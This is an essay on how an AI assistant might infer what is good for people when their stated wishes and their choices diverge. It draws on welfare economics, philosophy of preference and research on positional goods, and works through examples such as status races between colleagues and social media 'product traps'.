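People may choose things that harm them because they don't know the effects, suffer from addiction, care too little about the future, or want to hurt themselves. Asking them in advance what they want helps with addiction and impatience, because the temptation is further away, but it doesn't help with ignorance. A man who wrongly believes that fasting will cure his diabetes will say he wants a fasting plan and then follow it. Asking also doesn't help with someone who wants to hurt himself and says so. Gabriel warns that even a clearly expressed intention can be irrational or misinformed.

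People also have preferences about how others live, including their sexuality and private behaviour, and some people simply want others to fail. Here words may be worse than choices. Most people have few opportunities to act on their disapproval of the neighbours, but they can express it to a pollster or an assistant at no cost. Spite is different, because few people admit to it. An assistant that went only by words would therefore miss some malice and pick up a lot of moralising. (Envy and the wish for status raise a similar question about which preferences to count.)

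Finally, people adapt their wants to bad conditions. Gabriel quotes Amartya Sen's observation that someone who has had a life of misfortune and little hope may be more easily reconciled to deprivation than someone who grew up in better circumstances. This makes people's words as unreliable a guide to what is good for them as their choices. A woman whose family never let her study may turn down a free course and also say she doesn't want to take it. Her words and her choice agree, so a model of the gap between them would not help an assistant with this problem, which may be the most serious of the three.

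Gabriel considers what people would want if they were informed and rational, then what is objectively in their interest. He ends up favouring principles that combine some direction by the user with limits on harm, rather than instructions alone. Others propose that an AI system follow the norms of its role. Both proposals rely on a standard that doesn't come from what people say or choose.

### Letting words decide

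The best argument for deferring to what people say is that they use words to make decisions as well as to describe themselves. If a patient refuses an operation, her doctor must not treat the refusal merely as evidence about what she would enjoy. A request to an assistant has some of the same force. If the man who asked for serious news is shown gossip because his clicks predict that he will like it, the app fails to follow his instruction, even if he enjoys the gossip. But this argument is about who should decide, and it doesn't show that what he asked for is good for him.

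Beshears and colleagues argue that what people say is also useful evidence of what is good for them. They accept that people sometimes say things to impress others, but point out that people also act for that reason. People can also state their plans when there is no choice to observe. A diner can say at any time of day how many courses she plans to eat, but she chooses only at the restaurant. People can also say how sure they are. In one experiment, those who chose index funds with low fees were more confident in their choice than those who chose funds with high fees, so low confidence may be a sign that a choice is a poor guide to what is good for the person.

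However, people often don't act on what they say they want. At one company that Beshears and colleagues discuss, two-thirds of the employees in a survey said they were saving too little. A third of them planned to save more within two months, but almost none did. Procrastination or a wish to sound prudent could explain this.

What people say also depends on the circumstances in which they say it. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) note in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that people judging how satisfied they are with their lives can give extra weight to whatever they happen to be thinking about. A man who has just read about a corrupt judge may ask for more court reporting than he would have wanted an hour earlier.

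### Letting reflection decide

Someone can want a cigarette and also want to stop wanting it. In a 1971 essay, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called the second want a second-order desire, a desire about one's own desires. One of his examples is an addict who hates his addiction but takes the drug anyway. Another addict might be glad to be addicted. The two may take the same drug equally often, but it seems wrong to say that each is getting what he wants.

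The main attraction of giving authority to endorsed preferences is that a person's words and choices both become evidence of those preferences. We can therefore trust one person's words and another's choices without contradicting ourselves.

But it is hard to say why being about another desire should give a desire more authority. A person can pick up a wish to be ambitious from her colleagues as easily as a wish for an expensive watch. If a second-order desire needs a third-order one to give it authority, the series has no obvious end.

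Adding information and good reasoning helps, but Gabriel points out that it does not guarantee a good result. On David Hume's view, a person can be fully informed, reason perfectly about means, and still want something harmful to himself or others. Some philosophers reply that rationality also rules out worthless aims, such as devoting one's life to counting blades of grass, though they disagree about which aims it requires. In practice, nobody can observe what a person would want after ideal reflection, so an assistant would have to estimate it, and the estimate might depend more on its designers' idea of good reflection than on the person.

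### Welfare economics when choices conflict

The economist John Beshears and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences, which are inferred from people's choices, from normative preferences, which represent their actual interests. They expect the two to differ most under five conditions, all of which apply to saving for retirement: people passively accept a default, the options are complicated, people have little experience of the choice, someone is marketing to them, and the costs and benefits fall at different times.

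They then describe six kinds of evidence about normative preferences:

- a statistical model that separates a person's tastes from her biases
- choices people make when there is no default
- choices people make after long experience
- the average choice of many people, if their errors roughly cancel out
- what people say they want
- the choices and advice of people who know the subject well

In some settings, experience changes people's choices a good deal. New credit card holders pay four times as much in fees as experienced holders do, and after paying a fee, a person is a third less likely to pay it again the next month. The early fees therefore look like mistakes rather than a preference for paying late. Brief instruction has much less effect. In one study, employees took a two-page survey explaining that they were missing free money from their employer, but it did not get them to join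 the savings plan.

The value judgement is easiest to see in the statistical model. The woman who plans on Sunday to go to the gym stays at home on Monday, and an economist could estimate from this behaviour that β, the measure of her present bias, is 0.7. To say what is good for her, the economist might then set β to 1, so that the 10 units of health outweigh the 8 units of effort and she should go. Setting β to 1 assumes that present bias shouldn't count, which the economist has to defend on grounds other than her behaviour.

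Beshears and colleagues compare a good adviser to a doctor, whose patients are free to ignore the advice. They think a government should advise people only when many of these measures agree and people can easily decline, and should leave people alone when the measures conflict.

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to manage without any claim about a person's true interests. They describe each decision as a pair (X, d). X is the set of options, and d is an "ancillary condition", a feature of the situation that may affect the choice but that an adviser treats as irrelevant to how good the options are. Examples are the time of choosing and which option is the default. They then define a relation P*:

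x P* y if, under every d, the person never chooses y from a set that also contains x.

P* can't have cycles. Suppose that a P* b, b P* c and c P* a, and that a person can choose from all three. She won't choose b when a is available, c when b is available, or a when c is available. She would then choose nothing, but Bernheim and Rangel assume that she always chooses something from the set. An adviser who follows P* will therefore never lead her through a series of improvements back to where she started. Under P*, an option is also never a mistake if she would choose it from the set in front of her. Bernheim and Rangel prove that no other relation with this property ranks more pairs of options.

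P* doesn't settle the comparisons that matter most here. Suppose the app offers serious news, gossip, or the same gossip with an advert before every story. The man never chooses the version with adverts when he can have the one without, so P* ranks gossip without adverts above gossip with them. But he chooses serious news when he decides the night before and gossip when he decides on the night itself, so P* does not rank those two. Bernheim and Rangel accept this ambiguity as an accurate reflection of conflicting choices.

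To get further, an adviser has to discard some of the choices. Bernheim and Rangel would discard those in which the person misunderstood the options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes step into the road after looking only to the left, which doesn't show that they prefer being in an accident. In earlier work on addiction, they argued that repeated use of a drug disrupts the brain's forecasts of reward when the user is near reminders of the drug. If so, an adviser has a reason to set aside choices the user makes near those reminders and go by commitments made elsewhere. This reason does not apply to the man with the news app, who knows what gossip is and what he gets from it.

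Suppose a reader asks for serious news but chooses gossip. Bernheim and Rangel explain why asking him which choice should count can't settle the question. He has to answer in advance and away from the gossip, just as he did when he asked for serious news. Someone could argue that people properly appreciate a pleasure only when it is in front of them. Letting him fix tomorrow's list of stories tonight may reveal present bias, but it does not show that tonight's choice is the better guide to what is good for him.

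Choices made in advance can also be distorted. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment in which workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later. Workers were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were probably hungrier, regardless of the delivery time.

Counting does not settle the question either, because the result depends on what we count. On every day before Monday, the woman thinks she should go to the gym on Monday, and she disagrees only on Monday itself, which seems to favour going. But she may decide on the day far more often than she makes plans, so counting decisions instead of days could favour skipping the gym.

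### The rational self inside the person

The philosopher Daniel Hausman calls attempts to remove mistakes from people's choices and recover the preferences underneath "preference purification". Infante and colleagues object that this assumes an inner rational agent, a self with complete and consistent preferences inside a psychological shell that distorts them. They see no evidence for such an agent, though psychologists have found plenty of evidence for the processes that make up the shell.

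Infante and colleagues illustrate the problem with a man called Joe, who takes cake or fruit in a cafeteria depending on which is at the front of the counter. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who made this kind of example famous, suggest that an adviser should help people choose as they would with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. So Infante and colleagues imagine SuperReasoner, who has all of these but is otherwise just like Joe. He knows exactly how much healthier the fruit is and how much he would enjoy the cake, but he has no way to calculate how much enjoyment a given amount of health is worth. He may find that neither option is better overall, feel drawn to the one at the front, and take it. Infante and colleagues can think of no principle of sound reasoning that this would break. If they are right, Joe has no hidden preference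 between cake and fruit for the cafeteria's manager to discover.

The objection does not apply to every mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that a household makes a mistake when it pays more than it needs to for the same electricity, because price ranks the options objectively. The objection is strongest when different kinds of good compete, such as health and pleasure in the cafeteria, or being well informed and relaxing in the news app.

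The objection also applies to some of the repairs more than others. Beshears and colleagues write of a "true preference" that errors can obscure, which is close to the idea Infante and colleagues reject. Bernheim and Rangel's P* doesn't require one, and Bernheim has since described the approach as defining welfare directly by choice instead of by well-being or underlying objectives. Infante and colleagues still see a resemblance to the idea they reject when Bernheim and Rangel discard choices made with impaired reasoning. But we can discard the pedestrian's step into the road just because she didn't see the car, without assuming she has a complete set of preferences inside her.

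Hausman denies that purifying preferences requires an inner agent. *The Econ within or the Econ above* recounts his example of a woman who cares about her health but sometimes binges on sugar and immediately regrets it. He argues that we can infer from her concern for her health, her regret and the known effects of sugar that she would choose fruit if she were rational. The article develops this reply by defining purified preferences as those a person would have if her attitudes fitted together properly, whatever process produced them.

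This reply works reasonably well for the woman with the sugar binges, because most of what we know about her suggests the same preference. In other cases, a person's attitudes can be made consistent in more than one way. The man with the news app could give up gossip, or he could stop feeling that he ought to follow the courts. Either change would make him consistent, so the reply defends the idea of a corrected preference but doesn't always give us one.

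Infante and colleagues would rather respect people's choices without looking for the preferences behind them. They cite Sugden's "opportunity criterion" as an example, and suggest that people who know their choices depend on context might still want others to respect those choices. But the cafeteria has to put something at the front of the counter, and the app has to put something at the top of the screen. Respect for choice rules out taking the other options away, but doesn't settle how to arrange them.

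### When there is no preference to find

Psychologists call a preference "constructed" if a person forms it in response to the question or situation. Infante and colleagues describe an experiment in which students who chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money valued the mug at a median of $3.12. Other students, who were given the mug first and then said at what prices they would sell it, valued it at a median of $7.12. Being told that you own a mug is hardly a good reason to value it at more than twice as much, but we can't tell from this which figure is wrong. Perhaps neither is wrong, and an assistant buying mugs for these students has no exact value to discover.

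This view explains why the search for a true preference so often fails, but it is easy to take too far. The two groups' prices differed by only $4, and students who have no exact price for a mug can still prefer it to a broken one. A preference can be definite about some comparisons and unsettled about others. Giving up the search too soon is also risky, because a company that decides its users have no real preferences can use that conclusion to justify creating profitable ones.

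Other choices have no answer even after the person has thought hard about them. In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) uses Jean-Paul Sartre's story of a student who had to choose between joining the Free French to fight the Nazis and staying with his elderly mother. The student found neither option better, but they were not equally good either. Philosophers call such options incommensurable.

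If the two options were exactly equal, anything that made fighting slightly more worthwhile should make the student prefer it. Suppose he learns that he could contribute a little more to the war than he had thought. He prefers fighting on these terms to fighting on the old ones, but still doesn't prefer it to staying with his mother. So the original options were not equal. A minority of philosophers think that one option is better in such cases and the person just doesn't know which. Wang disagrees, because the choice would seem hard even if the student knew exactly what would follow from each option.

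Wang argues that AI agents built as optimisers can't recognise choices like this. If a system gives every option a single score, one option scores higher or the two tie, and neither result describes the student's situation. A system can instead list every option that can't be improved in one respect without a loss in another. Both of the student's options would be on the list, but so would preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake, if those were the alternatives, so the list doesn't separate hard choices from easy ones. Wang acknowledges that language models differ because they can at least say that a choice is hard.

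If the student says he will fight and then stays at home, he may be neither a hypocrite nor weak-willed. He had good reasons for both choices, and stating his reasons for one did not remove his reasons for the other. Wang thinks people can often resolve such choices by deliberating until they form a preference they did not have before. If so, an assistant that predicts the student's choice and acts on it skips the deliberation that would have made the choice his own.

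### A smoker, Huckleberry Finn and a borrowed ideal

Suppose a woman smokes a packet a day but says she wants to quit. Beshears and colleagues cite figures suggesting that many smokers who say this mean it. In the United States in 2000, 70 per cent of smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41 per cent had stopped for at least a day in the previous year in an attempt that failed. These attempts are choices, just as buying cigarettes is, and they support what the smokers say. If the woman has thrown away cigarettes, paid for nicotine patches and regretted each relapse, we have good reason to think that quitting is her endorsed preference.

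A smoker might tell only her doctor that she wants to quit, when she has never tried to and has no wish to. She may know the risks and enjoy smoking enough to accept them, so her words are a poor guide to what she endorses. Smoking may still be bad for her health, though, and anyone who thinks her good consists in objective interests, and not in what she endorses, will judge her case differently.

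In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn travels down the Mississippi with Jim, who is escaping from slavery. Huck believes he ought to turn Jim in, but when two men searching for runaways approach, he lies to protect Jim. *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) treats this as a conflict between sympathy and a bad morality. Huck's principles are those of rural Missouri, where people regarded owning slaves as like owning any other property, and it has not occurred to him to question them. An assistant that followed his stated principles would have helped return Jim to slavery.

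Arpaly and Schroeder (1999), in *Praise, blame and the whole self*, call this inverse akrasia. Akrasia is acting against one's better judgement, and in inverse akrasia the act is right and the judgement is wrong. They use it against theories that identify a person's "real self" with reflective reason or second-order desires. On such theories, credit belongs to the part of Huck that wanted to give Jim up. Arpaly and Schroeder would instead consider the whole person, including how deep the beliefs and desires behind an act are and whether other deep ones oppose them. *Inverse enkrasia and the real self* describes related views on which a person's conduct can show what she truly cares about, even if she doesn't endorse it or know it.

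Defenders of endorsed preferences can reply that Huck hasn't reflected enough. If he had questioned what Missouri taught him, he might have endorsed what he did. This is plausible, but it depends on what we count as reflection. If Huck only thinks harder about how to apply his principles, he will become more certain that he should turn Jim in.

The case is also weaker evidence for trusting conduct than it appears. It concerns what Huck should do and whether he deserves praise for it, not what is good for him. He expects to feel equally bad whether or not he gives Jim up. And we side with his conduct because we already know that slavery is wrong. If a manager sincerely believed in equal treatment but kept rejecting applicants with foreign names, we would side with his words, even though his conduct conflicts with his principles just as Huck's does.

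Suppose a young lawyer says she wants to become a partner, as everyone in her office does. But she leaves at five whenever she can, turns down the cases that lead to promotion, and spends her evenings rehearsing with a choir. She isn't lying. She wants to be ambitious and feels guilty that she isn't, so her second-order desire supports what she says.

The lawyer took her ideal from her colleagues, but this does not discredit it, since most people learn their ideals from others. The smoker may have picked up her wish to quit from a health campaign. It matters more whether the lawyer would keep the ideal after spending time among people who don't share it and learning what partners' lives are like. If she would drop it with relief, her evenings at the choir were a better guide to what is good for her than anything she said about her career. If she would still want the partnership, and avoids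 the hard cases because she is afraid of failing, what she said was the better guide.

What the smoker who has tried to stop says is a better guide to what is good for her than what she does, while for Huck the better guide is what he does. Either could be the better guide for the lawyer, and her record so far is consistent with both possibilities. A rule that always favours words, or always favours choices, would therefore misjudge what is good for at least one of them.

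## Interests in rank and position

The young lawyer who says she wants to become a partner wants something her firm can't give to everyone. If it made every lawyer a partner, the title would no longer set anyone apart, and some lawyers would lose interest in it. A wish to spend more evenings singing is different because granting it to everyone wouldn't make singing less appealing.

A positional interest is an interest in one's standing relative to others. One kind, a rank interest, is a wish to have more than other people, or at least not less. The other, an office interest, is a wish to keep the powers of one's post. People act on both far more readily than they mention them, so either can make a person's choices differ from their words. An AI system could understand rank interests perfectly and still be unable to satisfy them for everybody.

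### Being ahead and staying in charge

In *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), the economist Fred Hirsch distinguished material goods, which become more plentiful as an economy grows, from positional goods, which do not. However rich a country gets, it has the same number of Rembrandts and about as much seafront, so who gets them depends on relative income. Hirsch also counted leadership jobs as positional goods. An organisation could divide a leader's tasks among a team, but then nobody would have the distinction of being the leader.

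Yvette Drissen points out in *A Losing Game* that philosophers have since changed the meaning of the term, and now call a good positional if its value to its owner depends on how much of it other people have. A master's degree is positional in this sense, because it helps an applicant less when more of her rivals have one, but not in Hirsch's sense, because universities can always award more. Most goods are only partly positional. A small house still keeps the rain out after the neighbours build a much bigger one, though its owner may like it less.

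Frank (2005), an economist who developed Hirsch's ideas, offers an evolutionary explanation of why people care about rank. Even in the worst early famines there was some food, and people with relatively large stores ate while others starved. Those who cared most about having more than their neighbours would have worked hardest for it and been more likely to survive. This is plausible, but foresight would also have led people to store food, so famines alone don't show that people value rank for its own sake.

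The idea of an office interest comes from the study of organisations, where researchers have long treated the people who run companies and government departments as having aims of their own. In 1971, the economist William Niskanen modelled senior officials as trying to enlarge their budgets. A manager may resist a reorganisation that would cut her headcount, even if no other manager would gain from it. A company that develops AI may oppose a rule that would end its lead. The company's interest is partly in rank, because a lead is always over someone else, but it may value the lead mainly for the influence it brings.

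One person can have a rank interest and then an office interest. In Drissen's example, Ana and Ben both want to lead their political party. Only one of them can, so their rank interests conflict. Once Ana wins, she also has an office interest in keeping the leader's powers, which can conflict with what is good for the party as well as with what Ben wants.

### Choosing between two worlds

In a survey published in 1998, the economists Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked people at the Harvard School of Public Health to choose between two imaginary worlds. In one, you earn $50,000 a year and other people earn $25,000. In the other, you earn $100,000 and other people earn $200,000. Prices are the same in both, so you could buy twice as much in the second. About half the respondents chose the first.

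The survey asked similar questions about other goods. Robin Hanson's blog post *Mea Culpa* quotes the finding that physical attractiveness and intelligence were among the most positional goods and vacation time the least. People apparently want to be more intelligent than others, but are content with a long vacation even if everyone else has a longer one.

Solnick and Hemenway (2005), in *Are Positional Concerns Stronger in Some Domains than in Others?*, followed this up with a wider range of goods. Health and safety were among the least positional. People cared more about rank in good things, such as restaurant meals, than in bad ones, such as unpleasant dental work. They also made more positional choices about public goods than about private ones, possibly because people care how their neighbourhood compares with others. The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*,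 cites social identity theorists who hold that the status of a person's group is an essential part of their self-esteem.

The survey results are less consistent about who cares most about rank. In 2005, Solnick and Hemenway found no significant effect of age, gender or income. In another survey, quoted by Hanson, women cared more than men about relative income, and students of economics, law and social sciences made more positional choices than students of technology and natural sciences. An assistant therefore shouldn't use such facts to guess how much a user cares about rank. People also don't necessarily want the largest possible lead. The University of Vermont summed up a later survey by Solnick by saying that Americans want to be "just ahead of the Joneses".

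All these answers are hypothetical. Social desirability probably lowers the share of people who choose the poorer world, because it sounds bad to prefer one in which everyone has less but you are richer than the rest. But some respondents may have chosen it for practical reasons, without caring about rank in itself. Someone who earns half as much as everyone around her may be unable to outbid them for a house near a good school, however cheap other goods are. The result for holidays fits this explanation, since other people's longer holidays don't make yours worse.

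### Why people rarely mention it

In *Are Positional Externalities Different?*, Frank observes that most of us learned as children not to worry about how our incomes compare with other people's. He calls this sensible advice, because someone else will always have more. It also teaches people to be ashamed of comparing. Admitting that one wants rank can lower one's rank, since few people admire a colleague who says he wants the corner office so that others won't have it.

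People rarely need to mention their interest in rank, because most goods that bring rank have other uses. A buyer can truthfully say that he chose a large car for comfort and safety, and leave out that he also wanted one bigger than his brother-in-law's. According to Hanson's theory of hidden motives, the buyer may not be aware of this himself. A manager has a further reason to keep quiet about her interest in rank. Her employer pays her to say what is good for the company, and her case against a reorganisation would be weaker if she added that she likes having twelve people report to her.

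Some evidence suggests that rank affects conduct. *The Power of Positional Concerns* (2008) found that professional athletes who earned less than the average performed worse as the difference grew. The effect was stronger in high-performing teams and among players who were better integrated. Resentment could explain this, but clubs may also hold down the pay of players they expect to decline.

Choices alone usually won't identify a rank interest either, because other motives could explain the same choices, which is also why people don't need to mention rank. Someone who buys a large car may love comfort. A more informative test would change what other people have and leave the person's own options as they are. If a man is happy with his pay rise until he learns that a colleague got a bigger one, his interest is at least partly in rank, or in fairness. One could also ask the manager what she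 would think of the reorganisation if the company guaranteed her post and her staff.

### Two colleagues and their assistants

Suppose that Ruth and Omar do the same job, and each can either go home on time or work late. Working late costs 3 in tiredness and lost evenings. Being ahead of the other is worth 5, and being behind costs 5. If they do the same, neither is ahead. In each cell, Ruth's result comes first:

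| | Omar goes home | Omar works late |
|---|---|---|
| Ruth goes home | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |
| Ruth works late | 2, −5 | −3, −3 |

Hirsch wrote of such contests, "If everyone stands on tiptoe, no one sees better." If Omar goes home, Ruth gains 5 − 3 = 2 by working late. If he works late, she loses 3 by working late too and 5 by going home. Working late is better for her either way, and for Omar too. So both work late, neither gets ahead, and both lose 3.

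Ruth and Omar would each save 3 by agreeing to go home, so their contest is not zero-sum, although people often use that term for such contests. In a zero-sum game, one side gains exactly what the other loses, so no agreement can help both. The value of being ahead does cancel out in this way, but nobody gains from the lost evenings. Drissen proposes the term "win-lose" for contests in which one person can do better only if another does worse, whether or not the amounts match.

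If Ruth and Omar each have a loyal AI assistant, both assistants will advise staying late, because each person does better by staying whatever the other does. The advice is correct, but Ruth and Omar still lose 3 each. An assistant that tried to be kinder by sending Ruth home while Omar stayed would leave her at −5.

If the assistants do the extra work themselves, the burden on each person might fall from 3 to 1. Each would then lose only 1 when both do it, but getting ahead alone would be worth 4 instead of 2, so the temptation would be greater. And if the assistants can do a second and a third round of extra work, each adding the same burden of 1, Ruth and Omar will soon be losing 3 each again.

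An assistant that learned only from choices would also misunderstand Ruth. She works late every evening because she prefers long hours to falling behind Omar, but the assistant might infer that she likes long hours. Although she would most like to get ahead of him, she would much rather they both went home than both stayed. Her choices never show this last preference, because she can't send Omar home.

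Less loyal assistants might avoid the race, but few people would want them. Russell imagines a household robot that leaves its hungry owner without dinner because people in Somalia need help more urgently. He argues that nobody would buy such a robot, so robots will need some loyalty to their owners. He also expects robots to coordinate with one another, which could help here. Ruth's assistant could offer Omar's a deal in which Ruth and Omar both go home at six. Each side would still gain 2 by cheating, so the assistants would need a way to check that both people had kept to the deal.

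Frank's essay suggests another remedy, a tax on positional spending modelled on pollution charges. In this example, working late leaves each person 2 better off than going home, whatever the other does. Any charge above 2 on working late would therefore make both go home, and neither would pay it.

Such limits don't always help everyone. *Cardinal Sins* (Hopkins, 2021) models a large population of people with different incomes who decide how much to spend on visible goods. If they dislike being below others and enjoy being above them, the best overall plan leaves everyone better off than free competition does. If being above others makes them uneasy instead, the best plan makes the rich worse off. Hopkins compares the rich here to a factory that pollutes a river and affects only people downstream. A rich man's loyal assistant would then have good reason to refuse the deal that his neighbour's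 assistant proposed.

### A product that its users would pay to remove

In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025) looked for a similar pattern in social media. They asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. To encourage honest answers, they told the students that they would later draw an amount at random and offer it to anyone who had asked for that much or less, so misstating one's price would not get a better offer.

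The students first gave a price for quitting alone. They then gave a price for quitting when the researchers were asking all the other participants at their university to quit as well. Finally, they said what they would pay, or need to receive, for every participant to deactivate the app, including themselves. *Product market traps in social media*, a 2026 policy brief by Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2026), gives these averages for users of each app:

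| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment needed to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment needed to quit when others are asked to quit too | $39 | $37 |
| Amount they would pay for everyone to quit | $24 | $6 |
| Share of users for whom the app had negative value | 60% | 46% |

The average user would want $55 to give up TikTok by themselves, but would pay $24 to have everyone give it up. Non-users were even keener to see it go, and 83 per cent of them would pay something to remove TikTok for four weeks, while 56 per cent would pay to remove Instagram. An aversion to phones or technology companies doesn't seem to explain this, because Bursztyn and colleagues found no such pattern for map apps.

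When the researchers asked users why they stayed, the most common answer was the fear of missing out, which 40 per cent of TikTok users and 76 per cent of Instagram users gave as their main reason. This fear differs somewhat from a wish for rank, because people who have it want to avoid being behind and may not care about being ahead. Suppose that Ruth and Omar gain nothing from being ahead but still lose 5 from being behind. Neither will start working late, because they would lose 3 and gain nothing. But if Omar starts for some other reason, Ruth will follow, because she would rather lose 3 than 5. After that, neither can stop alone without falling behind. An app can grow in a similar way when people who like it join first, and people who wish it didn't exist then join to avoid missing out.

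The study has limits. The researchers promised to carry out the campus-wide deactivation only if they recruited two-thirds of the students at a university. In a 2023 draft of the paper, Bursztyn and colleagues report that students put the chance of this at about 45 per cent for Instagram. Students who thought it more likely placed an even lower value on the app's existence, so doubt about the deactivation probably didn't cause the result. College students are also unusually heavy users who live close together, so the amounts may be quite different for other people.

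The students' words and payments don't match exactly either. Asked directly, 33 per cent of TikTok users and 57 per cent of Instagram users said they would prefer a world without the app. The TikTok figure is well below the share who would pay to remove that app, while the Instagram figure is above the equivalent share. But the direct question was about the whole world and the payment covered four weeks on one campus, so a student could welcome a month without TikTok and still not want it to disappear.

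The 2023 draft also includes a survey on luxury brands such as Gucci and Rolex, which bears more directly on rank. Of the people who had bought such goods for themselves, 44 per cent said they would prefer a world without any of the brands, as did 69 per cent of people who owned none. These answers deserve less weight than the payments because respondents had no money at stake and owners may have wanted to sound unmaterialistic.

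A student who keeps Instagram while her friends use it is doing what is best for her in the circumstances, and an assistant that blocked it would make her worse off. But an assistant that inferred from her hours on Instagram that she was glad to have it would often be wrong. She may most want something that isn't among her options, and she can easily tell the assistant that.

### Goetz's argument

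In 2010 Phil Goetz argued that interests in rank are a special problem for building an AI that gives everyone what they value. He took his examples from the memoirs of Hollywood figures, some of whom seemed to want the longest yacht without caring how long it was. If an AI gave everyone a Rolls-Royce, those who wanted a comfortable car would be happy, but nobody's status would rise. No AI can improve the average place in a single ranking of n people, because it is always (n + 1)/2.

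Goetz argued that some people want status as an end in itself, because they go on seeking it when they could trade it for the things it brings, such as friends or security. He also held that the AI must not remove this desire. People working on friendly AI generally agreed that it must preserve people's basic goals, and an exception for status would need a rule for deciding which other goals to correct.

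Goetz also rejected a solution in which the AI makes everyone feel admired without anyone needing to have low status. He thought that a wish to be above others is a wish for a certain relation to them, so an AI that provided only the feeling would replace that wish with a different one.

Memoirs of film stars are weak evidence about people in general, but the argument requires only that some people want rank for its own sake, and surely some do. It shows that an AI can't put everyone first, but an AI could still increase the total satisfaction people get from rank if some care about it more than others. Suppose Ruth gains 5 from being ahead and Omar loses only 1 from being behind. Putting Ruth ahead then produces a net gain of 4, so the contest is win-lose but not strictly zero-sum.

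Even people who lose rank can gain overall, because few people care only about rank. An AI could improve everyone's health and leave the existing order of status alone. That would avoid conflict with the people now at the top, but it would favour them merely because they got there first.

### Many hierarchies instead of one

If people care about different rankings, many of them can be near the top of one that matters to them. Suppose Ruth gives a weight of 5 to being better than Omar at chess and 1 to being better at gardening, while Omar's weights are the reverse. If each leads in their favourite, each gains 5 for leading there and loses 1 for trailing in the other, a net gain of 4. An assistant could help by introducing Ruth to a chess club instead of helping her work late.

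*Polycentric status contests* (2026) uses an economic model to argue that markets tend to split the worst status contests into competing hierarchies, and to turn the most damaging ones into contests for prestige that bring more benefit. This happens because suppliers have a reason to offer new kinds of status when people will pay more for it. Governments, by contrast, often prop up a single hierarchy.

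However, the total is above zero only because Ruth and Omar care about different things. If both cared equally about chess and gardening, each person's gain from one would cancel their loss from the other. People also can't just decide which rankings matter to them. A woman whose firm has passed her over for partner may get little comfort from being the best baker in her street. Attractiveness and intelligence, which were among the most positional goods in the 1998 survey, may be especially hard to escape, because strangers judge them everywhere. Adding new rankings also doesn't create more places in existing ones, and a party still has only one leader.

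### Giving rank a limited say

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on the philosophy of AI, has suggested a compromise in which an AI neither discards a person's wish for rank nor pursues it above everything else. It draws on the "moral parliament", where a person's values have delegates who debate and vote. Dai would give the drives for status some delegates, who sometimes get their way when this doesn't hurt the person's other values much.

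In the two-person case, suppose each assistant multiplies the value of rank by a weight w between 0 and 1. Working late then looks worthwhile only if 5w is more than 3, so w must be above 0.6. If both assistants use a weight of 0.5, both send their principals home, and nobody loses anything.

This works only if both assistants use the lower weight. If only Ruth's does, she goes home while Omar stays, and she feels the full loss of 5. A company selling restrained assistants would therefore have trouble competing with a company selling ruthless ones. The right weight also changes with technology. If AI cuts the burden of extra work to 1, the race resumes at any weight above 0.2, so a weight that prevents the race today may not prevent it next year. Dai's condition covers this in principle, since the harm to other values includes the harm from the race. But an assistant would have to foresee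 how others will respond and count the harm from those responses as well as from its own principal's next step.

### Leaving out envy and malice

The economist John Harsanyi, whose essay "Morality and the theory of rational behaviour" appears in Sen and Williams's *Utilitarianism and beyond*, proposed a stricter rule. He thought morality should aim to satisfy people's preferences, except antisocial ones. Russell reports that Harsanyi would entirely exclude preferences based on sadism, envy, resentment and malice. Harsanyi argued that goodwill towards one person can't oblige us to help that person hurt another.

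This answers part of Goetz's argument. An AI that declines to serve a man's envy hasn't removed the envy, just as a shopkeeper who won't sell him a weapon hasn't changed what he wants. Harsanyi's rule would also end the contest between Ruth and Omar. If their assistants ignore the pleasure of being ahead and the pain of being behind, working late only makes a person worse off by 3.

But the rule fits sadism better than it fits rank. A runner who wants to win a race wants the others to lose, yet she needn't wish them harm, and they have all agreed to compete. Resentment is an even harder case. An employee who learns that a colleague earns more for the same work may be envious, or may be right that the company is treating her unfairly, and she would ask for the same pay rise either way. If she is right, an assistant that dismissed her complaint as envy would help keep the unfair pay in place.

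Russell takes up Harsanyi's proposal and suggests that designers build in a "cautious" bias against preferences for other people's suffering. He also considers giving little or no weight to envy and to the pride people take in being better off than others. On a slide for a talk earlier that year, Russell (2019) more bluntly proposed to "zero out" such preferences. In the book he argues that they are common, and retells a story from the economist Jeffrey Sachs about a farmer in Bangladesh who had lost his house, his animals and one of his children in a flood. The farmer said he was pretty happy, because his neighbour had lost his wife and all his children.

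The book also gives two reasons for hesitation. One is that envy is hard to separate from a lack of care. Russell writes Alice's overall utility as her own well-being, w(A), plus a caring factor c times Bob's well-being, w(B). Suppose she also has a feeling of strength e about the difference between them, which is pride when she is ahead and envy when she is behind. Then

U = w(A) + c × w(B) + e × [w(A) − w(B)] = (1 + e) × w(A) + (c − e) × w(B).

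If e, the weight Alice gives to envy and pride, is larger than her caring factor c, she will give up some of her own well-being to make Bob worse off, as a sadist would. Now suppose that c is 0.5 and e is 0.3. Alice then puts a weight of 1.3 on her own well-being and 0.2 on Bob's, so she will give up one unit only if Bob gains at least 6.5. A second Alice, who feels no envy or pride but has a caring factor of only about 0.15, makes the same choices, so an assistant can't tell which Alice it works for from any amount of data on what each gives Bob. If the assistant sets e to zero, it should conclude that the first Alice would give up one unit for a gain of 2 to Bob, while the second would still require a gain of 6.5.

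Asking Alice whether she envies Bob would help only a little, because she will say that she cares about him and deny envy whether or not she feels it. It might be more useful to watch how she treats him once he earns more than she does. Many people mind being behind more than they enjoy being ahead, which the formula ignores. If Alice becomes less generous after Bob overtakes her, envy is a likely cause, though she may just think that he needs her help less.

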